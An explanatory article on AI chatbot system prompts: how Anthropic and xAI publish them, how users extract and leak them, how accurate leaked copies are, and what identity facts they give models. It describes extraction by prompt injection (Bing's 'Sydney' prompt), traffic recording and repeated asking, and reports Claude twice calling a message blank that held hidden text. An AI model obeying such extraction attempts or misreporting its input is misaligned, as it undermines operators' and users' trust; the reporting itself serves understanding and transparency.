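# What chatbot system prompts tell AI models about themselves

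## What a system prompt is and how the texts became public

A system prompt is text that a company places before every conversation with its AI assistant. The language model behind the assistant, a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text, processes the system prompt before the user's first message. Users normally don't see it. It typically contains the model's name and maker, the current date, descriptions of the available tools and rules for the model's behavior. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Meta AI all use one. At first, outsiders knew these texts almost entirely from leaks. Anthropic has published the core of Claude's system prompts since August 2024, and xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025. The other large companies still don't publish theirs, so users have to extract them.

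### What the model receives

The model processes a conversation as one long document that begins with the system prompt, followed by the user's messages and the model's replies in order. Software marks where each part begins so the model can distinguish the company's text from the user's. The whole document has to fit into the context window, which is the most text the model can process at once.

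The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Talking to it does not change its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, and a new conversation starts from the system prompt alone. When an assistant seems to remember last week's chat, software has copied notes or excerpts from that chat into the new context window. Even within one conversation, software has to send the model all the earlier messages again with each new one. Simon Willison, a software developer, found an example in June 2025. Anthropic had let users build small apps inside Claude that could send questions to the model through a function that took one piece of text and returned another. The function kept no history, so Anthropic's instructions, which Willison reproduces in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, required every request to contain the complete conversation so far.

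What the top of the document is for is easiest to see in an invented example, three lines long:

> You are Marlow 3, an assistant made by Example Labs.
> Today is Tuesday, 1 December 2026.
> You can search the web.

Suppose Example Labs stopped collecting training text in March 2026. Without the second line, the model would have to guess how many days remain until Christmas, because its only evidence about the current date would be the latest text it was trained on. The first line is there because people wrote most of the training text before Marlow 3 existed, and that text often mentions Marlow 2 and rival assistants. Training can teach a model its own name, but a line in the prompt is cheaper and easier to correct. The third line is there because the company may offer the same model with web search on in one chat and off in the next, so training can't establish whether search is available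 in the current chat. The line also prompts the model to use search. A model produces only text, so it searches by writing a request in an agreed format. Software then runs the search and puts the results into the context window.

Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, included a line of this kind, stating that Donald Trump is the current president of the United States and took office on 20 January 2025. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, explains that the model would otherwise deny that Trump was president, because its knowledge from training became sparse around that time and it had learned that he falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, had reliable knowledge up to January 2026, and Anthropic dropped the sentence from its prompt.

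The company stores the system prompt as a template, which software fills in for each chat. In Claude's prompts, the software replaces the placeholder {{currentDateTime}} with the actual date and time. xAI's template for Grok 3 includes its line about web search only when search is on. Two people using the same assistant on the same day may therefore get different system prompts.

A company can change a model's behavior much faster by editing its system prompt than by training it. According to *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, training starts with a document, the "model spec", that lists the values the company wants. People and AI systems turn that document into thousands of questions with good and bad answers, then train the model on them, often for weeks or months. An edit to the system prompt applies from the next conversation and stops applying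 as soon as somebody deletes it. Most of a model's knowledge and manner comes from training. The prompt adds information that training could not have contained and corrects behavior that training got wrong. For example, Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, points to a line in the prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that forbids the model to start a reply with "Certainly", an instruction that would be unnecessary if the model didn't have that habit.

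### The app and the API

The system prompts that Anthropic publishes are those of its consumer apps. *System prompts*, the index page of Anthropic's archive, explains that the web, desktop and mobile versions of Claude use a system prompt at the start of every conversation to supply up-to-date information, such as the current models and products, and to encourage certain behaviours. An earlier version of the page gave the current date as the example instead. Both versions add that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, through which developers send text to the model directly.

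A developer who uses the API can write a system prompt or go without one. Willison built a command-line program with a setting for the system prompt that works with models from several companies. A business that builds its own product on another company's model, called an operator, has the same choice on a larger scale. The same model can therefore go by Claude in Anthropic's app and by another name in an online shop's help window, and the published prompt applies only in the app.

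However, a model used through an API may also receive instructions that the developer did not write. On 15 August 2025, Willison sent the words "current date" to OpenAI's GPT-5 through the API without a system prompt, and it replied with the correct date. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the same date in French. OpenAI had evidently inserted its own text before the developer's. Tommy Hughes extracted what may be that text. It included the date, a statement that the model was being used through an API, and a default verbosity of 3, on a scale where 10 meant the fullest possible answer. Willison could not confirm the text but thought it was probably accurate, and he asked OpenAI to document such additions.

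### Leaks first, then an archive

Outsiders obtained system prompts before any company released them. In February 2023, users extracted the system prompt of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, now Copilot, through prompt injection, which means typing messages that lead a model to disregard its instructions. According to the May 2025 news report *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, the extracted text included an instruction to keep secret Microsoft's internal alias for the chatbot, "Sydney".

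Anthropic first disclosed a system prompt in March 2024, when Amanda Askell, a researcher at the company, posted the one for the newly released Claude 3 and went through it in detail. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a July scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, describes this as a one-off. Anthropic made a lasting change on 26 August 2024, when it added system prompts to its public documentation. The first batch covered Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each text was dated 12 July 2024. Alex Albert, then Anthropic's head of developer relations, promised on X that the company would log changes to the default prompts of its website and mobile apps. He gave no reason for this in the post as VentureBeat quoted it. VentureBeat reported that developers welcomed the release, and remarked that Anthropic had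 beaten the jailbreakers, who had made a hobby of extracting prompts.

Anthropic has kept the promise for more than two years. By June 2026 the archive held prompts for thirteen Claude models, several in three or four successive versions, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The prompts were all on one page until Anthropic split it into an index and a page for each model, a change that Willison (2026) noticed on 2 September in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. Anthropic keeps updating the pages. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has an entry of 9 November 2026 that lists models newer than Opus 5. The entry also describes a June suspension of two other Claude models, an event Claude knows about "only from this notice".

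The archive covers the core prompt but omits, among other things, the sections that Anthropic adds when a user switches on features such as web search or memory. Still, its dated versions let readers compare prompts over time, which a single leak does not. Willison has built a program that checks Anthropic's pages once a day and stores each prompt as a new version of the same file, back-dated to its release, so that anyone can see word by word what Anthropic added or cut between two models. He uses an OpenAI model to summarise the changes. He does not trust Claude to summarise its own system prompts, since material from them might influence its opinions.

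### Grok's prompts on GitHub

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began to publish in May 2025, within days of an unauthorized edit to the prompt that had Grok bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company put Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and undertook to keep publishing them there. It gave its reason at the time. As Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* relates, xAI expected the move to strengthen public trust in Grok as a truth-seeking AI. (Neowin also took it for the first such release by a leading AI company, which overlooks Anthropic's nine-month-old archive.) The statement quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* promises measures to improve Grok's "transparency and reliability". Igor Babuschkin of xAI had put the principle more simply in a post,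 since deleted, that Willison preserved: "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do."

xAI describes the repository as prompts for its chat assistant and for the @grok bot on X. By November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), an update of the July scorecard, it also held the prompt for the "Grok Explain" feature and the texts that xAI puts in front of developers' requests to Grok through the API. It did serve its purpose for a time. In July 2025, after users found Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions before it gave its own, xAI changed the prompt and anyone could read the new lines on GitHub. But employees had to copy each change over by hand, and Willison noted in the same month that a passage xAI blamed for a run of antisemitic replies had never appeared there.

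The repository has since fallen behind. The *AI Safety Index* gives December 2025 as its last update, and SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks software projects, showed no changes for six months as of the end of May 2026. Both still describe the prompts as regularly or actively updated, which was true in 2025, but the dates and the list of contents are better evidence. The list in the Index ends with Grok 4, although outsiders were by then sharing a prompt for Grok 4.2.

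### Coding tools

Several companies that do not publish their chat prompts do publish the prompts of their coding tools, which run on a developer's own computer and let a model read files, write code and execute commands. These prompts are public because they are part of the program, and the companies have released the programs as open source. Google released Gemini CLI in June 2025 with its main system prompt in a single file. Mistral, a French company, released Vibe in December 2025 with its prompts in separate documents. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Kimi CLI, from the Chinese company Moonshot, are also open source, and in July 2026 Willison was reading the source code of xAI's coding agent.

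These files can show more than a leak would. In April 2026, OpenAI added a command to Codex that keeps the model working until it reaches a goal. Willison found that the feature consisted mainly of two prompts that the software adds at the end of a turn, so a user who extracted the system prompt from the top of a conversation would have missed both.

Anthropic does the reverse, publishing its chat prompts but withholding those of its coding tool, Claude Code. Willison called this a deliberate choice. Users can still get the text, because Claude Code runs on their machines and has to send its prompt from there. Mario Zechner wrote a tool, claude-trace, that records everything Claude Code sends to and receives from Anthropic, which let Willison read the instructions. A prompt captured this way does not depend on the model repeating it correctly.

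### The community collections

Prompts that outsiders extract tend to end up in public collections. The best known is probably *System Prompts Leaks*, a GitHub repository with prompts from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, GitHub Copilot, Perplexity and other products. The user asgeirtj maintains it and adds prompts as companies release new models. MeshKore's *system_prompts_leaks* (2026), an entry in a software directory, listed the repository with 40,807 stars, or user bookmarks, in June 2026. xAI's official repository had about 4,100 stars at the end of May.

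A typical entry in another collection, *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), consists of the product's name, a "leaked date" of 23 April 2025, a link to the shared Grok conversation in which the text appeared, and the text. The date is three weeks before xAI published any system prompts. The link lets readers see how someone got the model to produce the text, which matters because the company rarely confirms the result.

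Some system prompts are harder to extract than others. In July 2025 Willison asked ChatGPT for the prompt of its new study mode, a setting for learners, and got the same text from several differently worded requests. Willison took the matching answers as a sign that the text was real, and observed that OpenAI mostly no longer seemed to guard such prompts. New leaks still make news, such as the one Ofonagoro (2026) reported in October 2026 in *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints*.

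### Who publishes in late 2026

Of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic is the only one known to keep an up-to-date public record of its chat assistant's prompts. xAI's public record stops in December 2025. The Index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, found no published system prompts for the current models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral or the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. In April, Willison had called Anthropic the only major lab to publish its prompts, which is right if you count only archives that are still maintained.

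DeepSeek, Meta and Z.ai have released the weights of leading models, so anyone can run a copy and write its system prompt. The July 2025 scorecard notes that this reveals nothing about the prompts in their own chat services, which the companies did not disclose.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI says that it instead provides transparency "primarily through this Model Spec". It commits to more transparency when it makes significant changes to a model's behaviour, including changes made through system messages. A specification sets out intended behaviour for many products over months or years, but it does not contain the date, list of tools or wording that a system prompt gives the model for a particular conversation.

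Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, not to the public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the code, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign.

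## How complete and how accurate the available texts are

Anthropic's archive is incomplete, and most leaked copies are unconfirmed. Knowing how software puts a prompt together for a particular chat helps in judging both.

### How software assembles a live prompt

The live prompt is the text at the start of a user's actual chat. In current Claude models, it begins with the core prompt. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), a Korean page that gives the prompt in English, shows how a core prompt is organized. It starts with product information, then covers refusals, tone, users' wellbeing and political even-handedness, and ends with the knowledge cutoff. Each topic is enclosed in a pair of labelled tags.

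After the core prompt, the software adds a feature block for each feature that is on, such as rules for citing web pages or for using notes from earlier chats. It also adds each tool's name, an explanation of when to use it, and a formal list of the inputs it accepts. The list for a search tool can be very short, since the tool needs only the words to search for. In Claude's settings, users can also write preferences about tone or formatting and choose a writing style, and the software passes these on in every new chat.

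Last, the software fills in the placeholders. The published Fable 5.1 prompt has {{currentDateTime}} where *Claude System Prompt (claude.ai chat interface)* (2026), a copy of the earlier Fable 5 prompt that a user posted in June, has "Tuesday, June 09, 2026". The date placeholder was in the second line of the Claude 4 prompts of May 2025, but in Fable 5.1 it comes a few lines before the end. Willison connects the late position with caching. A company can store the result of processing a text's opening and reuse it for every chat that begins the same way, so it is more efficient to put anything that changes near the end.

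Some text is added only during the chat. The published Fable 5.1 prompt names six reminders and warnings that Anthropic may insert later, for instance when a message triggers an automatic filter, but it does not include their wording.

### What Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic has added a notice to its archive's index page that states the archive's limits. For current models, it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Other chats, including those with web search on, get unpublished versions. So the core prompt varies between chats, as do the blocks that the software attaches to it.

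The June copy of the Fable 5 prompt comes from a chat with web search on, and it requires Claude to search for current news without asking permission. Under the published Fable 5.1 prompt, Claude instead gives its latest information, warns that it may be out of date and points the user to web search. The prompts are for different models, so the comparison is loose, but Anthropic's notice would lead one to expect this kind of difference.

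Anthropic had earlier left the tool descriptions out of the system prompt it published for Claude 4. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) praised the company for publishing the prompt but complained about the omission. He found the missing descriptions in a copy that Pliny, a pseudonymous collector of leaked prompts, had posted a few days earlier. That copy began with the same material as the published text, followed by the tool descriptions. The search instructions alone were 6,471 tokens long (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes).

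Because of these gaps, the archive can miss changes that matter to users. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares leaked copies of the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts, and two of the changes it describes are absent from the published core. The older prompt suggested one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research, while the newer one gives no numbers and lets Claude use as many calls as a good answer needs. Anthropic also expanded the list of financial details that count as sensitive. The list includes salary and account balances but not rent payments or savings goals, which Claude may therefore store.

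The clearest example of the gap is end_conversation, a tool that lets Claude permanently end a chat. The published prompt for Fable 5 allowed Claude to use the tool on an abusive user after one warning. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic replaced that passage with one about staying helpful and keeping self-respect when a user is abusive, and the tool's name no longer appears. A reader comparing the two texts could easily conclude that Anthropic had withdrawn the tool.

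In reply to a question from Willison, Fable 5.1 gave rules for ending a chat in two situations. If a user asks it to end the chat, it must first make sure the user knows this is permanent. If a user is persistently abusive, it must try several times to redirect the conversation, then give a clear warning, and end the chat only if the abuse continues. It attributed these rules to a separate block that follows the core prompt, and listed similar blocks for memory, past chats, web search and citations, and file creation. Willison concluded that crucial parts of the prompt are still unpublished.

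His evidence is the model's own account, and such accounts can be false. In November 2026, Pliny hid the sentence "I like turtles" in a tag that Claude's website attaches to each message. Claude replied twice that the message was blank. Pliny then asked it to guess which animal he liked, and it answered "turtle". For end_conversation, however, other evidence supports the model's account. Anthropic had published rules for the tool three months earlier, and it acknowledges that some versions of the prompt are unpublished. The rules therefore very likely moved to an unpublished block, though their exact wording is less certain.

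### How outsiders obtain a prompt, and what goes wrong

Outsiders can get unpublished prompt text by leading the model to repeat it, reading it in an installed program's files, or recording what the program sends to the company's servers. Files and network traffic give the exact text, but only when it is on the user's machine, as it is with coding tools. A chat service can assemble its prompt on its own servers, so for ChatGPT or the Claude app, collectors depend mostly on what the model writes when they ask.

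A model that writes out its instructions may paraphrase or invent. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, obtained what looked like system prompts from 41 models. They judged only 2% of them verbatim, while 68% amounted to a basic identity and some generic principles. Eleven models named the wrong developer. The researchers reached the models through an API service, where there may be no company prompt to repeat, so some of these texts are probably just how the models have learned to describe themselves. Grok's text was much better, scoring 0.89 for similarity in meaning to the prompt that xAI had published, where 1 is a perfect match.

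Copies can also be incomplete. Whoever posted the June copy of the Fable 5 prompt noted that the copy only summarizes the roughly 20 tool definitions, because they were repetitive machine-readable text. Many closing tags are also missing, and remarks such as "(end claude_behavior)" replace some of them. The site that hosts the copy labels it user-generated and unverified.

A third danger is that a collector may piece a file together from several chats. Prompts differ from chat to chat, so the result may be a document that no model ever processed in that form. Even an honest and exact collector has to decide what belongs to the prompt. On the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026, Pliny posted a file of 953,659 characters. The core prompt that Anthropic published for the same model has 31,881. According to 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on a Chinese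 news site, about 196,000 characters of the leaked file deal with behavior, memory and safety. Descriptions of 128 tools take up another 330,000, and the description of one tool, which displays web apps, is longer than the whole published prompt. The remaining 428,000 characters are 44 skill manuals, step-by-step guides to jobs such as filing an expense claim or booking a table by phone.

According to the article, Anthropic published less than 3.4% of the text. That figure depends on comparing prompts from two different products and on counting the skill manuals. Pliny got the file by breaking into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to 凤凰网, but the published prompt is for the chat apps. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026), a study of 407 prompts, excludes Claude Code's bundled tool and skill documentation as not part of the system prompt.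 Without the skill manuals, Pliny's file is about 16 times as long as the published text instead of 30 times. The material on behavior, memory and safety alone is about six times as long.

### Ways to check a copy

People usually check a leak by repeating the extraction, as Willison did with ChatGPT's study mode, because a model that invents a prompt will tend to invent a different one in a new chat. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that matching results don't prove accuracy. A model that learned a fixed description of itself in training will also repeat it consistently.

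A text is better supported when a second collector has obtained it independently, but this is rare. Patsakis and colleagues found no matching file in another collection for 341 of their 407 prompts.

Readers can check a leaked prompt against any part of it that the company has published. The formatting rules that Breunig quotes from the leaked Fable 5.1 prompt match the ones on Anthropic's page word for word, including a missing full stop. This match confirms the published part of the leaked text but only indirectly supports the search and memory rules further down, which Anthropic has not published.

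A model's behavior can also confirm that a passage is in use. The Fable 5.1 prompt contains an invented example in which a parent wants a birthday banner with a very fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognizes the hedgehog as Sonic, a video-game character, and offers a comet-tailed axolotl on a skateboard instead. When Willison sent the parent's request to Claude, it offered the same axolotl in nearly the same words, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance.

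### Five published prompts beside their leaked copies

Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, of the University of Piraeus, took their 407 prompts from four community collections in June and July 2026. The prompts belong to products from 62 companies. Of these prompts, 155 are for chat assistants, 108 are for coding agents, and 45 are for autonomous agents, app builders and search assistants. The other 99 are fragments or belong to small embedded assistants. Only 31 are official texts, all from Anthropic. The other 376 are leaked or reconstructed, and the researchers could not verify them. They counted 370 distinct documents after allowing for near-duplicates, but kept the duplicates in the data as evidence that a capture was faithful.

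For five Claude models, the collections held both the published prompt and a leaked one. The researchers compared each pair by containment, the share of all five-word runs in the published prompt that appear verbatim in the leaked file. The rule "Claude never uses bullet points when declining a task" has nine words and therefore five such runs. If the leaked copy had "refusing" instead of "declining", three of the five runs would not match and containment would be 40%, although the meaning would be the same. High containment is therefore strong evidence of literal copying, though light paraphrase may explain a low figure. Extra text in the leaked file doesn't affect containment.

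| Model | Published prompt (words) | Leaked prompt (words) | Leaked ÷ published | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 6.5 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 5.0 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 5.8 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 7.4 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 8.1 | 38% |
| Mean | 3,080 | 20,215 | 6.6 | 76% |

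In four of the pairs, the leaked file contains between 76% and 94% of the published text verbatim. This is the best evidence so far that the collections hold real prompts, at least for Claude. Even a perfect copy could score below 100%, because a chat with web search on gets a different version of the core. The 38% for Sonnet 4.6 is harder to interpret, and Patsakis and colleagues flag it without explaining it. The model may have paraphrased, or the leaked copy may correspond to a different dated version of the published prompt. Without that pair, the mean containment is 86%.

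The leaked texts also divide their words differently between topics. On average, safety accounts for 34.5% of the words in the published prompts and 8.9% in the leaked ones, while tools account for 17.1% and 57.2% respectively. The leaked prompts still contain more words about safety, roughly 1,800 against 1,060 if one multiplies the average shares by the average lengths. Safety's share is smaller because the words about tools grow from about 530 to more than 11,500. Anthropic's published prompts thus make Claude's instructions look more focused on safety than they are as a whole, even though they omit some of the safety text.

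By the study's own percentages, only about 11,000 of the 17,000 additional words in the leaked files are tool and protocol material, although the study describes all of them that way.

Containment also works across companies. The prompt for RooCode, an open-source offshoot of the coding tool Cline, shares 54% of its five-word runs with Cline's, which shows that the measure can detect known copying. The prompt for Tencent's CodeBuddy shares 50% with Cline's, and the sentence that gives the assistant its identity is the same except for the name. The prompts for Anthropic's and Perplexity's browser assistants share 40%, and the researchers could not tell whether one company had followed the other or both had followed a common convention.

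### Why leaks make a poor history

The collections hold prompts for successive models, but how much a company appears to have changed between versions depends on which texts are compared. Patsakis and colleagues counted the words added and removed from each version of Claude's prompt to the next. The average was 1,319 words per step in the published prompts for Sonnet models, which cover 12 dated releases, and 1,424 in those for Opus models. In a chain of leaked Claude prompts over a similar period, it was 15,049, more than ten times as many. The largest step, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, added 16,946 words and removed 9,959.

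Some of that difference may be real. The leaked files are much longer and include the tool sections, which Anthropic also rewrites, as Breunig's comparison shows. But a collector would produce the same kind of jump by having web search on one month and off the next, or by cutting the tool definitions from one file and not another. The researchers therefore treat the leaked chain as a sign of how unstable the record is, not as a history of Claude. In the leaked ChatGPT prompts, 9,632 words change per step, compared with 1,940 in the Grok prompts. OpenAI has no archive to check the ChatGPT figure against.

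### Configuration or values

Commentators often read leaked prompts as revealing what a company really values. To test that reading, the study sorted the text of all 407 prompts by function. A program split each prompt into blocks of about a paragraph and assigned each block to the category whose typical words it matched best.

| Function | Share of classified words |
|---|---|
| Tools and protocols | 58.0% |
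| Formatting and style | 12.4% |
| Other | 11.7% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
| Safety policy | 5.4% |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% |
| Legal and intellectual property | 2.1% |
| Defences against injected instructions | 0.2% |

Patsakis and colleagues also counted 4,725 lines with emphatic words such as CRITICAL, NEVER or MUST NOT. Of these, 639 concern tools, 478 file editing and code safety, 468 formatting, 111 identity and 56 harmful content, so there are about 11 times as many emphatic lines about tools as about harm. They conclude that a leaked prompt is closer to a configuration file, the list of settings a program starts with, than to a statement of values.

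The sorting is rough, and the researchers call their figures directional. They checked 48 blocks, six from each category, and found that the program had sorted 35 (73%) correctly. It got four of the six right for tools, and four of six for safety. An automated procedure did the scoring, not a person. A block with several purposes counts only towards its main one, so a safety sentence inside a long paragraph about a tool is not counted in the safety total. A single coder assigned the labels for the type of product and its general stance, and nobody checked them.

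Still, errors on that scale could hardly reverse the result, because the prompts contain more than ten times as many words about tools as about safety. A standard readability program, which shares no rules with the classifier, found that difficult words fall from about 30% of the text in short prompts to about 15% in the longest, as one would expect if the added length is mostly plain, repetitive tool text. Like settings, the prompts can also go out of date. The one for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, has 34,900 words and includes 922 web addresses, dates, version numbers, model names and similar items that can go out of date, though many are repeats. Of the 407 files, 286 contain instructions to be brief and separate instructions to be thorough. These don't necessarily conflict, but they do suggest that people added to the text piece by piece.

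So the conclusion is accurate about what most of the words are for, but it is much weaker evidence of which instructions matter. A tool's description has to list every input the tool accepts, while a prohibition may need only one sentence. In Fable 5.1, Anthropic added a sentence that forbids Claude to tell anyone that self-harm works or helps, even if the person says so first. That sentence is far shorter than the instructions for displaying a web app, but in some conversations it could matter more than anything else in the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that "a single sentence can carry decisive policy weight".

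The count of emphatic lines has a similar weakness, because it can miss rules that are stated calmly. Claude's published rule against helping with weapons, for example, plainly states what Claude does not do and has none of the words on the study's list. Companies may use capital letters for the rules that a model tends to break, since they have little reason to emphasize a refusal that training has already made reliable. The study's figures suggest that it missed many prohibitions. Its separate search for the language of refusal or inability found 220 lines about safety, and 1,998 more that its word lists could not assign to any subject.

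The result also depends on the mixture of products. In prompts for coding and autonomous agents, more than 80% of the words are about tools, and the coder labelled all of those prompts "operational". Of the 155 prompts for chat assistants, the coder judged 152 to have a cautious or truth-seeking stance. The study's labels therefore support a more mixed reading of chatbot prompts than its title does.

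Some instructions about tools are also instructions about values. According to 凤凰网's description of the Fable 5.2 file, Claude must begin phone calls by saying it is an AI assistant calling on the user's behalf. It must refuse to trade shares or transfer money even if the user authorizes it, and it may not store a medical diagnosis in its long-term memory. A program that sorts instructions by keyword would probably file these under tools and memory, although they are rules about honesty, caution and privacy.

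## What the prompts say about name, developer and model

A chat assistant's prompt usually begins with a sentence that gives the assistant's name, and often its developer or model. Anthropic adds about a page of facts to Claude's prompt, covering the company's other models and products and its recent news.

### The statements side by side

Of the newest statements, only the one for Claude Opus 5 comes from an official text. The ChatGPT statement comes from *ChatGPT 5 System Prompt A*, a copy that the GitHub user Zei33 posted from a session with GPT-5. The Gemini statement comes from *Gemini System Prompt*, a copy that another GitHub user, mkaramuk (2026), posted from a session with Gemini. The Grok 4 statement comes from *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy. *What are system prompts*, an online guide, quotes the opening of a leaked Claude prompt, and *Gemini in Chrome*, a page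 on the same documentation host, quotes the one for Google's browser assistant. The API statement comes from the hidden GPT-5 prompt that Tommy Hughes extracted.

| Product | Identity statement | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." | Leaked | 27 September 2025 |
| GPT-5 through the API | "You are an AI assistant accessed via an API." | Leaked | 15 August 2025 |
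| Claude Opus 5 | "The currently selected version of Claude is Claude Opus 5." | Published | 9 November 2026 |
| Claude app | "The assistant is Claude, created by Anthropic." | Leaked | 17 February 2026 |
| Grok 4 | "You are Grok 4 built by xAI." | Unofficial copy | 13 July 2025 |
| Gemini | "You are Gemini. You are a helpful assistant." | Leaked | 21 May 2026 |
| Gemini in Chrome | "You are Gemini. You are an authentic, adaptive AI collaborator" | Leaked | 2026 |

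The Gemini statements name neither Google nor a version. For Gemini 3 Flash, at least, Google put the version in a separate block of facts. According to *Accidentally Uncovering the Gemini Flash 3 System Prompt*, a blog post, that block identifies the model as "the Gemini 3 Flash, designed for Web" and as running in the free tier. Google tells the model to use the block only for questions about its capabilities. The API statement for GPT-5 contains no name, presumably because developers choose names for their own products.

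Readers depend on outsiders' copies of the Meta AI and Perplexity prompts. *System Prompts Leaks* added files for Meta's Muse agent and its coding tool in early October 2026. By then it also listed prompts for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the ChatGPT and Grok statements above reflect 2025 practice. The Copilot example dates from 2023, when Copilot was Bing's chatbot and its prompt contained the secret alias "Sydney".

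### "You" and "Claude"

OpenAI, xAI and Google address the model as "you". Anthropic describes Claude in the third person, as in "Claude never curses unless the person asks". Such a description can guide the model only if the model treats "Claude" as its own name. The first sentence of the leaked prompt of February 2026 identified the model as Claude. The published core for Opus 5 has no such sentence, and it never states outright that Anthropic created Claude, although it mentions "Anthropic's products". An unpublished part of the prompt may include one, or Anthropic may rely on Claude having learned its name and maker in training.

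### The product section of the Opus 5 prompt

The 9 November 2026 version of the core prompt for Opus 5 opens with product information, which Anthropic introduces as background "in case the person asks". It first names the selected version, Claude Opus 5, and calls it a powerful model for complex challenges. The June prompt for Fable 5 made stronger claims, of a kind that go out of date with the next release. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian page that gives the prompt in English, describes Fable 5 as the most intelligent generally available model and, a paragraph later, as the most advanced generally available Claude model.

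The section then covers the ways to reach Claude, including by voice through Apple CarPlay, and lists the five most recent public models: Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Each comes with its API name, such as 'claude-fable-5-2', which developers have to put in their requests exactly, so a model that guessed the name wrong would write code that fails.

The list also shows why Anthropic can't leave such facts to training. Opus 5 has reliable knowledge only up to the end of May. The first version of its prompt, dated 24 July in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), lists Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. By November, Anthropic had replaced three of the four entries and added Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5.

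The Mythos tier is above Opus. Its first model, Claude Mythos Preview, is open only to a small number of trusted organizations. The current models in the tier, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safety measures. In the prompts of 24 July and 30 October, those measures covered biology, cybersecurity and research on language models. The November prompt, which introduced version 5.2, omits research on language models without explanation.

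The prompt also includes the news that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. These events happened after Claude's training data ended, so without this information Claude might tell a user who mentioned the suspension that it never happened. Anthropic tells Claude to confirm the events matter-of-factly, not to share its opinions on export controls, and to look for newer information when it can search.

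The remaining entries are other products, including the coding tool Claude Code, Claude Cowork for office work, assistants inside Chrome, Excel and PowerPoint, and a version for the workplace chat service Slack. After the list, Anthropic writes that "Claude's product knowledge ends here". If users ask about prices, message limits or how to do something in the app, Claude should say that it doesn't know and give the address of the support site. It should refer developers' questions to the documentation site. The text is slightly inconsistent, because it suggests that Claude search the Slack product's documentation and shortly afterwards states that Claude has no access to documentation.

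xAI used the same method for Grok 4. The July 2025 copy lists which apps and subscriptions include Grok 4 and Grok 3, sends questions about price to two web pages, and adds, "Do not make up any information on your own." It also contains the flat statement that xAI has no other products, which somebody would have had to remember to delete when xAI launched one.

A company can avoid this upkeep by having the model look up the facts. In October 2025, Willison intercepted Claude Code's prompt and found an instruction to fetch the current documentation whenever a user asks what the tool can do. He called it "infuriating" that other assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude's chat app, answer questions about themselves so badly. He wasn't surprised, though, because a model's training data is older than the latest version of the product.

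### When Claude is not the model the user expects

Users of the Claude app can change models in the middle of a chat. The new model receives the whole conversation, which may include an earlier assistant reply that reads "I'm Claude Haiku 5.5". The new model could take this for a mistake and apologize, or it could give that name as its own. Anthropic therefore warns the model in the system prompt that earlier messages naming a different model or knowledge cutoff "may still be accurate". In June, Fable 5's prompt had the same warning in slightly different words.

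The other case arises without any action by the user, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that send queries on some topics, such as cybersecurity, to a less capable model. If a user selects Fable 5 and the safeguards pass the query to Opus 5, the sentence about the "currently selected version" is wrong from the user's point of view. A separate notice in the Opus 5 prompt explains that the user may have chosen Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2, and includes a passage from Anthropic's blog that Claude can quote. According to that passage, Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes catch harmless requests, but on average they trigger in less than 5% of sessions. The notice is phrased as a possibility, and nothing else in the core prompt indicates whether it applies to the current chat.

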